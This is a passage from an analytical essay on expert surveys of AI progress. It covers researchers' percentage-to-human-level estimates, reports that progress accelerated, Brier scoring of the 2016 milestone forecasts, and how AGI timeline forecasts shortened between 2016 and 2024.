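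Someone who studies image recognition could at least choose between these scales. Knowledge representation has no error rate to start from, and it is unclear what human level would mean for optimization or learning theory, which some respondents named in 2016. The surveys cover fields that benchmarks miss, but an answer of 5% may describe quite different amounts of progress in different fields.

The answers about language are the easiest to compare with later events. At a constant rate, language research would reach human level in 2093 by Cardie's answer of 20% and in 2196 by Kautz's 10%. Language models already complete many programming tasks that take people hours. They haven't reached human level in everything that involves language, but another 67 to 170 years now looks far too long. The measured records don't cover robotic grasping, so they provide no check on Dollar's answer of under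 1%.

### Reports of acceleration

Answers to the question about acceleration are probably more reliable, since respondents only have to compare two periods they lived through. In the 2016 survey, 67% said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and 10% said the first half. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 and again found that most saw faster progress in the second half.

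The typical respondent in 2016 was comparing the early years of deep learning with the next few, not the periods before and after it. A six-year career in mid-2016 began in mid-2010, so its first half included deep learning's breakthroughs in speech in 2011 and in image recognition in 2012. For image recognition, the measured record agrees with the majority. The winning log error in the ImageNet competition improved by an average of 0.29 a year from 2011 to 2013, and by 0.59 a year in 2014 and 2015. In 2023 the median respondent had worked in the area for five years, so almost none of that career predates deep learning in any field.

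Three of Hanson's veterans, Kelley, Kautz and Legault, said progress in their fields had sped up, starting between about 2011 and 2013, when deep learning was taking hold. In 2012 nobody on Hanson's list had reported a speed-up. Three people is a very small sample, and they may have been reacting to the publicity around deep learning. But they worked in different fields (data analysis, language and robotics), and two of them said there had been no acceleration before then. Their answers are modest evidence against the claim that deep learning changed nothing.

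The larger surveys add little evidence on whether progress has sped up, because memory and the choice of scale both bias researchers towards answering "faster". New researchers know little about their field and may notice less of what it achieves, so later progress can seem faster by comparison. A straight line in Elo is also an accelerating curve on Felten's ExpElo scale, so a researcher's report of acceleration and a chart showing a straight line can both be correct.

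### How expert forecasts have turned out

Forecasts of specific achievements avoid the problem of the undefined percentage because they can be checked against later events. Respondents in 2016 also estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or winning at a particular game. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared a selection of these forecasts with events and found six too early and six too late, mostly by small margins. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* gives the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. This score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The experts did only slightly better, but they did not consistently underestimate progress.

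Researchers' long-range forecasts have shortened considerably. In 2016 their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), that date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. The 2024 figure comes from the survey described in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which probably included too few people from the leading AI companies.

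Researchers' forecasts suggest that the pace surprised them, but much of the change in those forecasts came at once, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which they expected AI to be able to do all tasks moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average. Grace and colleagues also found that the wording of the question alone could double the expected wait, from 17 years to 34. The shift in forecasts is better evidence that researchers changed their opinions than that progress measurably changed.

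Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has surveyed a standing panel of AI experts, who disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem, a famous type of mathematical problem, by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. The panel's members also estimated what share of the panel would later choose a "rapid" description of AI in 2030, and the Institute at first reported the result as a probability. *Introducing LEAP* recounts that the Institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

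In 2026 the Institute said recent results suggested that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmark scores. This differs from the 2016 forecasts, whose errors were balanced, and it goes against the idea that experts in the field routinely exaggerate its speed. Experts can underestimate scores even when the pace of progress is constant, so the finding doesn't show that AI sped up again after 2025. In the earlier example of a benchmark with an S-shaped curve, capability rises at a constant rate while the score goes from 1.8% to 12% and then to 50%. An expert who added the previous year's gain to the 12% would have forecast 22%, less than half the actual score.
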